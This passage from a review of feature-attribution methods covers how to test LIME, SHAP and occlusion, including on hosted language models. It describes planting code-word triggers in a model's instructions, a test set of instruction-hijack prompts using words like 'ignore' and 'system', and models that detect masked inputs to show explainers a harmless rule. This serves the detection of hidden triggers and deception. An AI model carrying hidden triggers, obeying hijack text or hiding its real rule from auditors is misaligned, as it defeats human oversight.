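Their argument fits the three-feature example well. All eight scores there are exact, so measurement error can't explain why the tests disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several diverse tests and reporting where they disagree, which is sensible as long as nobody averages the results into a single ranking. For most uses, one test matches the claim better than the others:

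| Claim | Matching test | Result on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing this feature alone would lower the score | remove it and query once | true of x3 only |
| The score depends on these k features together | comprehensiveness at that k | for k = 2, x1 and x2 are the best pair |
| These k features are enough | sufficiency at that k | for k = 2, x3 with either x1 or x2 is enough |
| The values predict the size of changes | infidelity, with the changes stated | depends on the changes |

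The setting can sometimes narrow the choice further. The official interpretation of the American credit rules gives two example methods for finding the principal reasons. One compares the applicant with the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with the average of all applicants. Either average could serve as the baseline for testing the bank's letters, though the two may lead to different reasons.

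### Planting a rule provides a known answer

A test is more convincing if the investigator knows what the model relies on. The investigator can arrange this by training a model on data with a deliberate shortcut, such as a word that always appears with one label, and checking that the model uses it. A good attribution should then rank that word near the top. Sarpong and Commey describe such a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. The protocol requires training the model, which query-only access rules out.

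Delaunay instead plants the rule in the model's instructions, which anyone who can prompt the model can do. The model reads a routine medical note and rates how urgently the patient needs care. The rule tells it to answer "immediate" if the note contains a code word such as "velvet". Without the rule, the probability of "immediate" is below 0.02. The attribution methods can mask words in the note but not in the instructions, so they should rank the code word highest.

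Some rules name two or three code words. An "or" rule applies if any of them appears, and an "and" rule applies only if both do. In other cases the note also contains a decoy that doesn't trigger the rule. There were 86 cases, each with two types of question. The smallest of the five models followed the rule only 34% of the time, and the others 88% to 97%. Delaunay computed attributions only where the model had followed the rule, and left out the largest model.

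The table gives the share of code words among the top-ranked words, counting as many top words as there are code words:

| Rule | Evaluations | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP on probabilities | KernelSHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one word | 22 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| either of two words | 28 | 71% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| any of three words | 28 | 64% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| both of two words | 26 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
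| one word, with a decoy | 24 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both versions of KernelSHAP found every code word under the either-or rules, while occlusion and LIME missed many. The theory of redundant features predicts this, since deleting one of two code words leaves the other to trigger the rule. Occlusion still found 71% of them because deleting a code word lowered the probability slightly, from about 0.999 to as low as 0.97, and few other words had even that much effect. LIME's result also got worse with three code words, as expected, because its weight on redundant features shrinks faster than the Shapley value as their number grows.

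The evaluations are few, and they aren't independent because the same cases recur across models. The recovery results cover only 148 evaluations, including 20 with a code word in capitals. Delaunay describes them as covering all the evaluations in which a model followed its rule, but the reported rates imply about 529 of those for the four models.

### Log-odds help most with redundant pairs

Decision models often return probabilities close to 0 or 1, so Delaunay ran KernelSHAP on log-odds as well as on probabilities, using the same queries for both. Clipping the probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 kept the log-odds finite.

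The change of scale made no difference to finding code words under the either-or rules, since both versions found all of them. It did help to identify what kind of rule the model was following. A Shapley value can't do this, because it splits the credit equally between two code words under both an either-or rule and an "and" rule. Delaunay therefore also measured the interaction between each pair of words (their joint effect minus their separate effects), averaged over sets of other words. A negative value means that the words are redundant and a positive value that they need each other. The table gives the share of evaluations in which this measure identified both the right words and the right kind of rule:

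| Rule | Probabilities | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| either of two words | 82% | 100% |
| any of three words | 57% | 89% |
| both of two words | 100% | 92% |

Log-odds help when three words are redundant. Suppose, for example, that the probability is 0.99 with one code word, 0.998 with two and 0.999 with all three. If one code word is already present, the interaction between the other two is 0.999 − 0.998 − 0.998 + 0.99 = −0.007, which noise could easily hide. In log-odds, the same interaction is about −0.92.

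Log-odds did worse on the "and" rule because they also magnify small differences near zero. A drop from 0.001 to 0.0001 is negligible in probability but amounts to 2.3 in log-odds.

On ordinary inputs, whether KernelSHAP did better on log-odds than on probabilities depended on the scale of the test, which is another case of a method scoring better on a test that resembles it. When Delaunay measured comprehensiveness in log-odds across four models, KernelSHAP on log-odds did significantly better (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests). When comprehensiveness was measured in probabilities, the difference was not significant (p = 0.61).

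### Deleting words separates good rankings from random ones better than masking them

Delaunay also repeated the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests with a "[MASK]" placeholder instead of deletion. On the sentence-pair task, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness on probabilities fell from 0.658 to 0.584, and the other methods' results also fell. This fits Delaunay's point that the placeholder is unfamiliar to generative models.

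The results for a random order are stronger evidence for this. Removing words in random order should do little damage, but its comprehensiveness rose from 0.195 when words were deleted to 0.297 when placeholders replaced them. The placeholder therefore disturbs the model even when it replaces an unimportant word. As a result, KernelSHAP's lead over random order shrank from 0.46 to 0.29.

The choice between deletion and placeholders can also change which method scores highest. When the model rated the urgency of ordinary medical notes, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness with deletion (0.464, against 0.453 for KernelSHAP on probabilities). With placeholders, KernelSHAP had the highest (0.426, against 0.406 for LIME).

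### Planted rules are simpler than most behaviour

A planted rule makes one or two arbitrary words decisive. In ordinary text, many words usually have small effects that depend on one another, and the model learned to respond to them in training rather than from an instruction. Every method found "velvet", but this was easy because removing the word cuts the probability from 0.98 to below 0.01.

Occlusion did better than KernelSHAP in Delaunay's less artificial tests. In medical notes with no planted rule, 55% to 56% of occlusion's top words fell in the sentences that described the decisive symptoms, compared with 48% to 49% for KernelSHAP and about 33% for a random order. Occlusion also matched the words people had highlighted as evidence slightly more often. Both tests depend on the assumption that the model relies on the same words as a doctor or a careful reader would, so they partly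 measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

A third test used attempts to hijack a model's instructions, with words such as "ignore" and "system" marked as the likely triggers. These words made up 33% of occlusion's top words, compared with 23% of KernelSHAP's when it used log-odds and 9% when it used probabilities. Here, switching from probabilities to log-odds did improve the attribution itself. But the marked words came from a fixed list, and the model may have detected some attacks from other words.

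Even with a planted rule, what an attribution should show depends on its use. Delaunay's test requires an attribution to identify every word that could trigger the rule, so its results are a good reason to prefer KernelSHAP for finding hidden triggers in a prompt, but not for predicting the effect of a single deletion.

An investigator can make a planted test more relevant by copying the structure of the suspected behaviour. If two passages of a prompt state the same fact, for example, the investigator can plant an either-or rule. A few queries with and without each code word will confirm that the model follows the rule. Planting a rule works only for models that take instructions. A loan model that accepts only columns of numbers has no place for a rule, so the investigator can only try the attribution methods on a separate model with known behaviour.

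## What changes when the model is a language model behind an API?

A loan model returns a number that an attribution method can explain directly, but a language model's API often returns only text. Researchers have to turn that text into a score, and the same prompt may give a different score the next time. Both problems increase the number of queries needed, so some researchers compute the attributions on a cheaper open model instead.

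### Four ways to score generated text

| Score | What the interface must return | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer tokens | log-probabilities of both answers | one answer may be missing from the list |
| Likelihood of a fixed answer | log-probabilities of text the investigator supplies | few commercial interfaces offer this |
| Similarity to the original answer | text | depends on how similarity is measured |
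| Frequency of an answer over repeated samples | text | takes many queries |

Log-odds work when the answer is one of a few fixed words. For a true-or-false question, the score is

ℓ(x) = ln P("true") − ln P("false")

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (*Surrogate Fidelity*, 2026) add up the probabilities of nine versions of each answer word, such as "True" and "TRUE", because a model can split its probability among them. One answer may still be missing from the API's list of likely tokens when the model is nearly certain of the other. This happened for 15% of sentence removals in their main test with GPT-4.1, even though the API listed 19 tokens.

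Filling such gaps with an extreme value creates large false effects. In this test, it lowered the measured agreement between open and hosted models from 0.40 to 0.17. Dropping the incomplete cases avoids this distortion but excludes the cases where the model was most confident.

For models that reason before answering, the frequency of each answer over complete runs is a better score than the probability of the answer token, because it includes the prompt's effect on the reasoning. Once the written reasoning has reached an answer, the token's probability is usually close to 1, even if a different prompt would have led to different reasoning.

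### Few current interfaces return full log-probabilities

As of December 2026, access to log-probabilities varies by provider and model:

| Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| Claude | none |
| Gemini 2.5 | produced token and likely alternatives |
| Gemini 3.X | none |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | produced token if reasoning is off; alternatives on some models |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | probably none, because reasoning can't be turned off |
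| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | unclear; reasoning can be turned off |

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that they had since stopped working for previews of Gemini 3. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that it was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). A study that depends on log-probabilities can therefore lose its score partway through.

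Sources conflict on whether OpenAI's GPT-5 models return log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues state that the family exposes none, but users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained them from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning turned off. Requests for two or more alternative tokens failed on some of these models. Another user report, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes empty results when the output had to follow a fixed format, which is a common way to force a one-word answer. OpenAI's *model guidance* lists the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as unable to run without reasoning.

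If the API returns only the produced token's probability p, and the model has been told to answer "true" or "false", ln(p/(1 − p)) approximates the log-odds. The approximation becomes unreliable when p is close to 1, since other words may account for much of the remaining probability. Turning off reasoning to get log-probabilities also changes what is being explained, so the attribution may not hold for the model as people normally use it.

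### Repeated samples need large numbers

If a model gives an answer with probability p, the answer's frequency over n samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.9 and n = 100, this is 0.03. An occlusion value is the difference between two such frequencies, so its standard error is about 0.04. A sentence whose removal lowers the frequency from 0.90 to 0.85 is therefore hard to distinguish from one with no effect.

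Detecting that drop at two standard errors takes about 350 samples of each prompt. For a 15-sentence prompt, occlusion would need 16 versions and 5,600 queries. Ranking the sentences is slightly easier than measuring each effect, because every occlusion value uses the same estimate for the original prompt. An error in that estimate shifts all the values equally, so it doesn't change their order.

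Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero can reduce the variation. But Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* specifies that Claude 4.7 and later models reject temperatures below 1 and that the interface ignores the random seed. A temperature of zero also tends to produce the same answer almost every time, so small effects no longer show up in how often each answer appears.

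### Hosted models vary even at fixed settings

Chlenski and colleagues measured the variation that remains when the score comes directly from log-probabilities, without sampling any words. They ran each model five times on 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and removed each sentence of each prompt in turn. The open models they ran themselves gave identical results every time. The table shows correlations between runs for some of the hosted models:

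| Model | Log-odds of the answers | Attributions | Rank order of attributions | Attributions, compared with about two months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.992 | 0.953 | 0.869 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.996 | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.935 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 |

Attributions vary more than the answers because each attribution is a difference between two scores, and noise that is small relative to a score can be large relative to a difference. The rank order varies most for the GPT models because many sentences have almost no effect. Gemini's five runs were identical but differed from the run two months earlier, which suggests the hosted model changed. Runs to be compared should therefore be close together in time, preferably with the prompts for different methods interleaved.

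### Sentences cost less than words, and models agree on them more

Each BoolQ prompt had about eight sentences or similar segments, counting instructions and the question, and about 146 words. Occlusion therefore takes about nine queries per prompt when it removes one sentence at a time and about 147 when it removes one word at a time. The gap is wider if the score is a frequency, because removing a single word usually has a smaller effect, and smaller effects take more samples to measure.

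Different models also agreed more when the features were sentences rather than words. Chlenski and colleagues measured agreement as r², the squared correlation between two models' attributions. The median over all pairs of models was 0.45 for sentences and 0.17 for words. Agreement between open models, whose results were exactly repeatable, also fell from 0.40 to 0.17, so noise doesn't explain the drop. These results compare models under one method, so they don't show that two methods would also agree more on sentences.

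Features can also be whole instructions or examples in the prompt. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, vary the parts of a prompt and fit a regression to scores for the model's answers. For a closed model, the score can be whether the answer is correct or another language model's rating of it, so the method can work with only the model's text output.

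The demonstration used two open models and the question "3+2=". A prompt could include one of seven instructions, or none, and any combination of ten worked examples, half of them wrong. That allows 8 × 2^10 = 8,192 prompts, and each model processed all of them. Wrong examples made both models worse, and correct examples didn't always help.

A regression with one coefficient per part explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Since the score came from token probabilities and the prompts covered every combination, most of the remaining variation must come from interactions between the parts. For a closed model, fitting a regression with 18 coefficients would require only a small fraction of these prompts.

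### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

*Surrogate Fidelity* tests whether an attribution computed on an accessible model also holds for a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, which makes 55 pairs. For each pair they calculated two values of r², one for the models' log-odds on the original prompts and one for the changes in log-odds when a sentence was removed:

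| Test | Median agreement on predictions | Median agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| BoolQ, words | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank) | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ANLI (does one text follow from another?), three levels | 0.44 to 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 0.79 | 0.33 |

The ANLI and RACE values use a version of r² for more than two answers, so they are not directly comparable with the others. The models agreed more on predictions than on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. For an open model paired with a closed one, the median r² on BoolQ sentences was 0.40, so the open model's attributions typically explained 40% of the variation in the closed model's.

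Correcting for randomness in the hosted models raises the overall median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so randomness explains almost none of the shortfall. Some of the agreement is trivial, because removing the question moves most models away from their answers whatever the passage contains. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled the attributions among segments with the same role and position, for prompts where each model gave the same answer, r² was still 0.175. For passage sentences alone, the observed agreement was 0.40 and the shuffled value only 0.02, so the models do rely on some of the same evidence.

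#### The gap between predictions and attributions is partly an artefact

Chlenski and colleagues sum up their main result as models agreeing on the answer but often disagreeing on why. Their own additional analysis weakens this reading. Most models give positive log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false". These two clusters produce a high correlation even if the models' confidence is barely related within each cluster. Attributions are differences between log-odds, so the offset between the clusters cancels. Separating the questions by their correct answer changes the comparison:

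| BoolQ questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| correct answer "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| correct answer "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "true", and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "false", and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The comparison between 0.72 and 0.45 is therefore weak evidence that models reach the same answers for different reasons. Agreement on attributions matters more for anyone who wants to use a substitute model, and it is modest on every benchmark. Agreement on predictions is still useful for choosing a substitute, because pairs of models that agreed more on predictions also tended to agree more on attributions (rank correlation 0.94).

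#### Attention is similar across models but predicts little

With an open model, researchers can also read the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Average attention to each segment agreed closely among the open models, with a median r² of 0.90, but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

Part of the reason is that attention can't be negative, while removing a sentence can raise or lower the log-odds. Attention explained 20% of the variation in the size of the effects, ignoring their sign, or about 14% for passage sentences. These shares are still small, so similar attention patterns are poor evidence that two models would respond similarly to a removal. The removal test is more relevant and needs only queries.

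#### A substitute works best when one sentence decides the answer

In a case study, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single passage sentence. In the top third, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. Chance agreement in the top third would be 29%, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question gave 63%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not identify the questions on which it was a good substitute for GPT-4o.

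The pattern held for six hosted models, but it was weak when Qwen answered "false". A passage often supports "false" by leaving something out, and removing any one sentence can't reveal that. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen, the substitute, was right, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third. An auditor investigating a closed model's mistakes therefore can't rely on an open model that gets the same questions right.

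Agreement fell further when the researchers replaced the instructions instead of removing sentences. On 400 ANLI questions, the resulting changes in log-odds had an average r² of only 0.09 between models. An open model may therefore help find the evidence in a passage, but it poorly predicts how a closed model will respond to new instructions.

### Equal predictions leave attributions open

The running example shows how a substitute can match a model's predictions and still give the wrong attribution. Let the closed model be f = x1 + x2 − x1·x2 + 0.3·x3 and the substitute g = x1 + 0.3·x3. If x1 and x2 are equal in every real input, f and g return the same score each time. At the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0, 0), their attributions differ:

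| | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model f | (0, 0, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) |
| Substitute g | (1, 0, 0.3) | (1, 0, 0.3) |

One query to the closed model at (0, 1, 1) would reveal the difference.

Differences like this are common in tabular models too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares pairs of models on 24 datasets, in cases where both models predict the same class. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between their Shapley-based attributions was below 0.5. In one example, boosted trees and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions count most in one attribution and age counts most in the other.

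The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to the type of model. A linear model can't represent interactions, so it spreads their effects over individual features, while trees can learn them directly. But the study requires only that the models predict the same class, which they can do while returning quite different probabilities. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect different probabilities on the original input rather than different reasons for the same probability.

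### RoPE-LIME replaces repeated queries with an open model

Picov and Goru's RoPE-LIME queries the closed model only once:

1. Get an answer from the closed model and keep it fixed.
2. Remove parts of the prompt at random, and use a small open model to compute how likely the fixed answer is under each altered prompt.
3. Fit a weighted linear model to the changes. The weights depend on how far each altered prompt is from the original in the open model's representation of the words.
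4. Take the absolute size of each coefficient, divided by their total, as the attribution.

The last step discards the signs, so the result can't show whether a sentence supported the answer or counted against it.

Picov and Goru compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, a 2025 version of LIME that asks the closed model for a new answer to every altered prompt. They used 50 general-knowledge questions and labelled the five most influential words in each by hand. RoPE-LIME with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the labels better than gSMILE with GPT-4o mini, with an F1-score of 0.51 against 0.37. AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate the labelled words from the rest, was 0.56 for RoPE-LIME and 0.43 for gSMILE. Random scores average 0.5, so RoPE-LIME was only slightly better than chance and gSMILE was worse.

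On questions that require several facts, with sentences as features, RoPE-LIME matched the annotated supporting sentences better than occlusion did. For prompts with 9 to 11 sentences, the F1 score was 0.46 for RoPE-LIME and 0.27 for occlusion. However, the reported settings were the best of several tried on the same questions, which favours RoPE-LIME.

Both tests measure plausibility rather than faithfulness to the closed model, which may have relied on other parts of the prompt. This is a serious concern for words, since *Surrogate Fidelity* found a median r² of only 0.13 between open and closed models. The method is better suited to sentences. That study used occlusion and short fixed answers, so its figures may not carry over exactly, but a ranking is easy to check directly by removing the top-ranked sentence from the closed model's prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

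### The energy-based method trains its own substitute

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* trains a substitute on the closed model's own answers. The method, called ESCI, has two stages:

1. Collect many prompts and answers from the closed model. Train an energy model, which gives low values to prompts and answers that belong together and high values to mismatched ones.
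2. Train a second network to select the prompt sentences that fit a chosen answer sentence, using the energy model as the judge.

After training, ESCI needs no further queries to explain a new prompt, and querying the closed model with shortened prompts during training is optional. But ESCI learns mainly which sentences tend to occur together, and the paper describes the result as observational rather than causal.

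The paper tests ESCI by asking models to write biographies from lists of facts. It measures how much of a chosen sentence survives when the model sees only the selected facts, minus how much survives when it sees only the others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results under three scores were:

| Method | Entailment | Similarity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| LIME, from generated text | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
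| String matching | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Random selection | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.18 |

Higher values are better. LIME beat ESCI on all three scores, and did so again with Gemma 2 9B. String matching, which selects facts that share text with the sentence and needs no queries, beat ESCI on two. It is a strong baseline here because the biographies repeat the listed facts. The measure rewards longer selections, since a method that selected every fact would be scored with the whole prompt in one case and nothing in the other.

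ESCI's main advantage is that it saves queries, but how many it saves depends on the method it is compared with. Training the substitute takes 20,000 queries, and the paper's version of LIME takes 1,000 per prompt, so ESCI breaks even after 20 prompts. For a prompt of 15 sentences, occlusion takes 16 queries with one answer per altered prompt, so ESCI breaks even only after 1,250 prompts, or after 125 if occlusion uses ten answers each to reduce noise. If the provider changes the model, as seems to have happened with Gemini within two months, the substitute may need retraining.

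## Does agreement between methods show that they are right?

Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose a model has ten features, and each of two methods finds the most important one 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time, and both pick the same wrong feature 1% of the time. So when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. If the second method copies the first, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

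### The case for agreement

*XALIGN* presents a tool for comparing explanations that shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME attributions for a random forest beside the if-then rules in the forest's trees. The paper argues that a pattern shared by several methods is less likely to be an artefact of one technique. On German Credit, for example, all three methods linked savings below 100 Deutschmarks to bad credit risk, and many of the rules supported this. The paper also says that agreement doesn't show that the model is correct, fair or causally valid.

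Agreement among the three attributions is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values and so are nearly the same method. The paper also judges agreement only by eye. For one feature, whether the applicant had other instalment plans, all three attributions agreed but the rules indicated the opposite. The attributions may still be right, because a count of rules gives a rarely used rule as much weight as one that decides most cases.

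Causal discovery, the search for cause-and-effect links in data, is a similar problem where researchers can check agreement against a reference. *AutoCause* (2026) reports that on synthetic data, links found by three or four methods were correct more often than links found by only one. On river measurements, they were correct less often. Several methods agreed on links that don't exist in the river network, possibly because the data left out a common cause.

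### Methods with shared assumptions share errors

In the three-feature example, occlusion, the gradient and SmoothGrad assign zero attribution to x1 and x2, yet removing both features cuts the score from 1.3 to 0.3. All three methods use only the model's behavior near the input, so a fourth method that does the same would repeat the result without adding evidence.

Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and equal-weight LIME also agree exactly, on (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). These values would mislead someone who wants to know the effect of removing x1 alone, which is zero. The methods within each group agree with one another, so counting how many methods agree can't settle which attribution to use.

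Methods sometimes agree because they are designed to satisfy the same conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms, such as completeness, tend to produce similar attributions. Methods can also agree because they share a weakness that a dishonest developer exploits. *XALIGN* notes that adversarial models can manipulate both LIME and SHAP. For instance, a discriminatory model could recognise masked inputs and apply a harmless rule to them, and both methods would then describe that rule.

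*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found that SHAP and two gradient methods largely agreed with each other but only weakly matched measured effects inside GPT-2. The researchers changed each internal feature and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. The attributions' rank correlations with the size of these effects were 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction were not significant. The match may be weak partly because the attributions explained a small classifier trained on GPT-2's features, while the effects were measured on GPT-2 itself.

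Disagreement doesn't prove that a method is wrong either. In 2019, Jain and Wallace criticised attention weights as explanations because the weights correlated weakly with other attributions. Neely and colleagues report that later papers presented higher correlations as improvements. They object that judging a method this way assumes a single ideal ranking. If two words together create a contradiction, there may be no fact about which one matters more.

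### An attribution can be no better than a guess

Even an exact attribution may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether someone who sees only an attribution can tell how the model responds when one feature changes within a given range around the input.

They treat this as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income near the applicant's value (the first) or that it falls (the second). Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects the first hypothesis with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ. The main theorem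 states that no way of reading the attribution does better than this:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy both properties.
- Some baseline values of the feature lie outside the range of interest.
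- The possible models include functions that follow either hypothesis near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose an applicant earns $50,000 and the baseline income is $30,000. Two models both return 0.2 at the baseline and 0.7 at the applicant's income, but around $50,000 one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 in both cases, so the attribution can't show whether a higher income would raise the output. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give 0.5 for each model, so their agreement can't show this either.

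Bilodeau and colleagues' proof generalises this construction. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, they build a model that has both by adjusting the function outside the range of interest. This failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about, whereas Han and colleagues' no free lunch theorem guarantees a poor fit only in some neighbourhood, which may be a different one.

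The gradient does distinguish the two loan models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change, the gradient can distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one with a sensitivity and specificity of 1.

### How far the theorems reach

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out a method working well on most models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also measured average performance. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test inputs per network, they used each method's attributions to infer whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME with continuous noise sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

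The results on raising a feature are weaker evidence than they look. The test predicted an increase whenever the attribution was above a threshold, regardless of whether the feature was above or below its baseline. But a below-average income gets a negative Shapley value even if earning more would help. The test would therefore do little better than chance even on a linear model, where dividing the attribution by the feature's change from the baseline would give the exact slope. This probably also explains why Integrated Gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since the change is then never negative. The theorem is unaffected because it covers every way of reading the attribution.

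The theorem has other limits. It doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, and it leaves open whether the result holds for conditional Shapley values. It requires features with a range of values, so it doesn't cover a word that is either kept or deleted. It also isn't about how credit is shared, so the correct contribution of income to the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is still 0.5. The theorem is about methods that satisfy its conditions and still can't answer a particular question, so Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions, is inaccurate.

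*Prospector Heads* (2024) describes a method designed without completeness and linearity because of these theorems, but falling outside the theorems' scope doesn't guarantee that a method works. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of plausible models. It proves that gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, and that SHAP is not informative about decision trees. The slope at one point doesn't limit the score a fixed distance away unless something restricts how sharply the model can bend. An attribution is therefore informative only when combined with knowledge about the kind of model.

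### Asking the model about the change itself

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model about it. If an applicant wants to know whether earning $55,000 would change the decision, a single query with that income shows whether it would.

A question about a whole range takes more queries. Suppose the score's slope never exceeds L, and the user wants to detect any change of at least ε when a feature rises by up to δ. With n random queries in that range, Bilodeau and colleagues give a specificity of 1 and

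sensitivity = 1 − ( 1 − 2ε/(Lδ) )ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The sensitivity is lower if the largest change is at the very end of the range, because only half as many positions reveal it, and reaching 90% then takes eleven queries. Evenly spaced queries are better, since three of them, at increases of 0.015, 0.03 and 0.045, always reveal such a change.

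The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for ten features with the same limits, and a change confined to one corner of the range would take far more. An outsider also rarely knows L, and a decision tree has no finite L. Direct querying is therefore most useful for specific changes to a few features.

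### Averaging and voting across methods

Averaging reduces independent errors, such as the sampling noise in repeated runs of one method. Averaging the results of methods that measure different things gives numbers with no clear meaning. In the example, the average of occlusion, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients is (0.2, 0.2, 0.3). These values don't predict the effect of removing a feature or add up to the score's rise of 1.3.

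The average also depends on which methods the investigator includes. With enough queries, equal-weight LIME, KernelSHAP and GEEX also give (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). Adding them changes the average to (0.31, 0.31, 0.3), which moves the third feature from first place to last, although the investigator has learned nothing new about the model.

Pirie and colleagues propose AGREE, which combines the feature rankings from several methods, weighting each method's ranking by its average agreement with the others. This favours whichever family of methods has the most members. They combined LIME, two SHAP methods, Integrated Gradients and MAPLE, which builds local explanations from a random forest. They tested the combined ranking indirectly, by using it to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour predictor that uses the five most similar cases.

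For attributions of individual inputs, AGREE with case alignment matched or beat a plain average of ranks on seven of eight datasets. But a predictor with no feature weights matched or beat AGREE on six of the eight. For global explanations, AGREE did not significantly improve on the plain average. The test also measures whether the weights help a different predictor, which is poor evidence that they are faithful to the original network.

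Correlated features are another obstacle to a single consensus ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on the fact that different models can fit the data about equally well.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Another approach changes the model instead of the attributions. Schwarzschild and colleagues add a penalty for disagreement to the training objective, in a method called PEAR:

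total loss = (1 − λ) · prediction loss + λ · disagreement

The disagreement term compares the gradient with Integrated Gradients, using Spearman's and Pearson's correlations. On a table of California housing data, training with λ = 0.5 raised pairwise rank agreement between the two methods from 87% to 96% (chance is 50%). Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the objective did not include, rose from 56% to 79%. Increasing agreement generally reduced accuracy somewhat, by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset. The networks still outperformed linear models.

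Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data to check that the explanations had not become meaningless. LIME put at least one of these features in its top five for 11.8% of inputs after ordinary training and 9.1% after PEAR. This shows that LIME could still distinguish useless features from useful ones, but the test did not measure whether it divided credit correctly among the useful ones.

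PEAR also made the networks more nearly linear, and theory predicts that methods agree on such models. But linearity can't fully explain the agreement, because another training technique, weight decay, had a similar effect on linearity and barely changed agreement.

In the running example, agreement can rise without any method becoming more faithful. Suppose x1 and x2 are always both 0 or both 1 in the training data. The model g = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.3·x3 then returns the same scores as f on all the training data, so training for agreement could replace f with g without losing accuracy. Occlusion, the gradient and Shapley values all give (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) for g. They agree because the model has changed, and occlusion is no better than before at revealing the redundancy in f.

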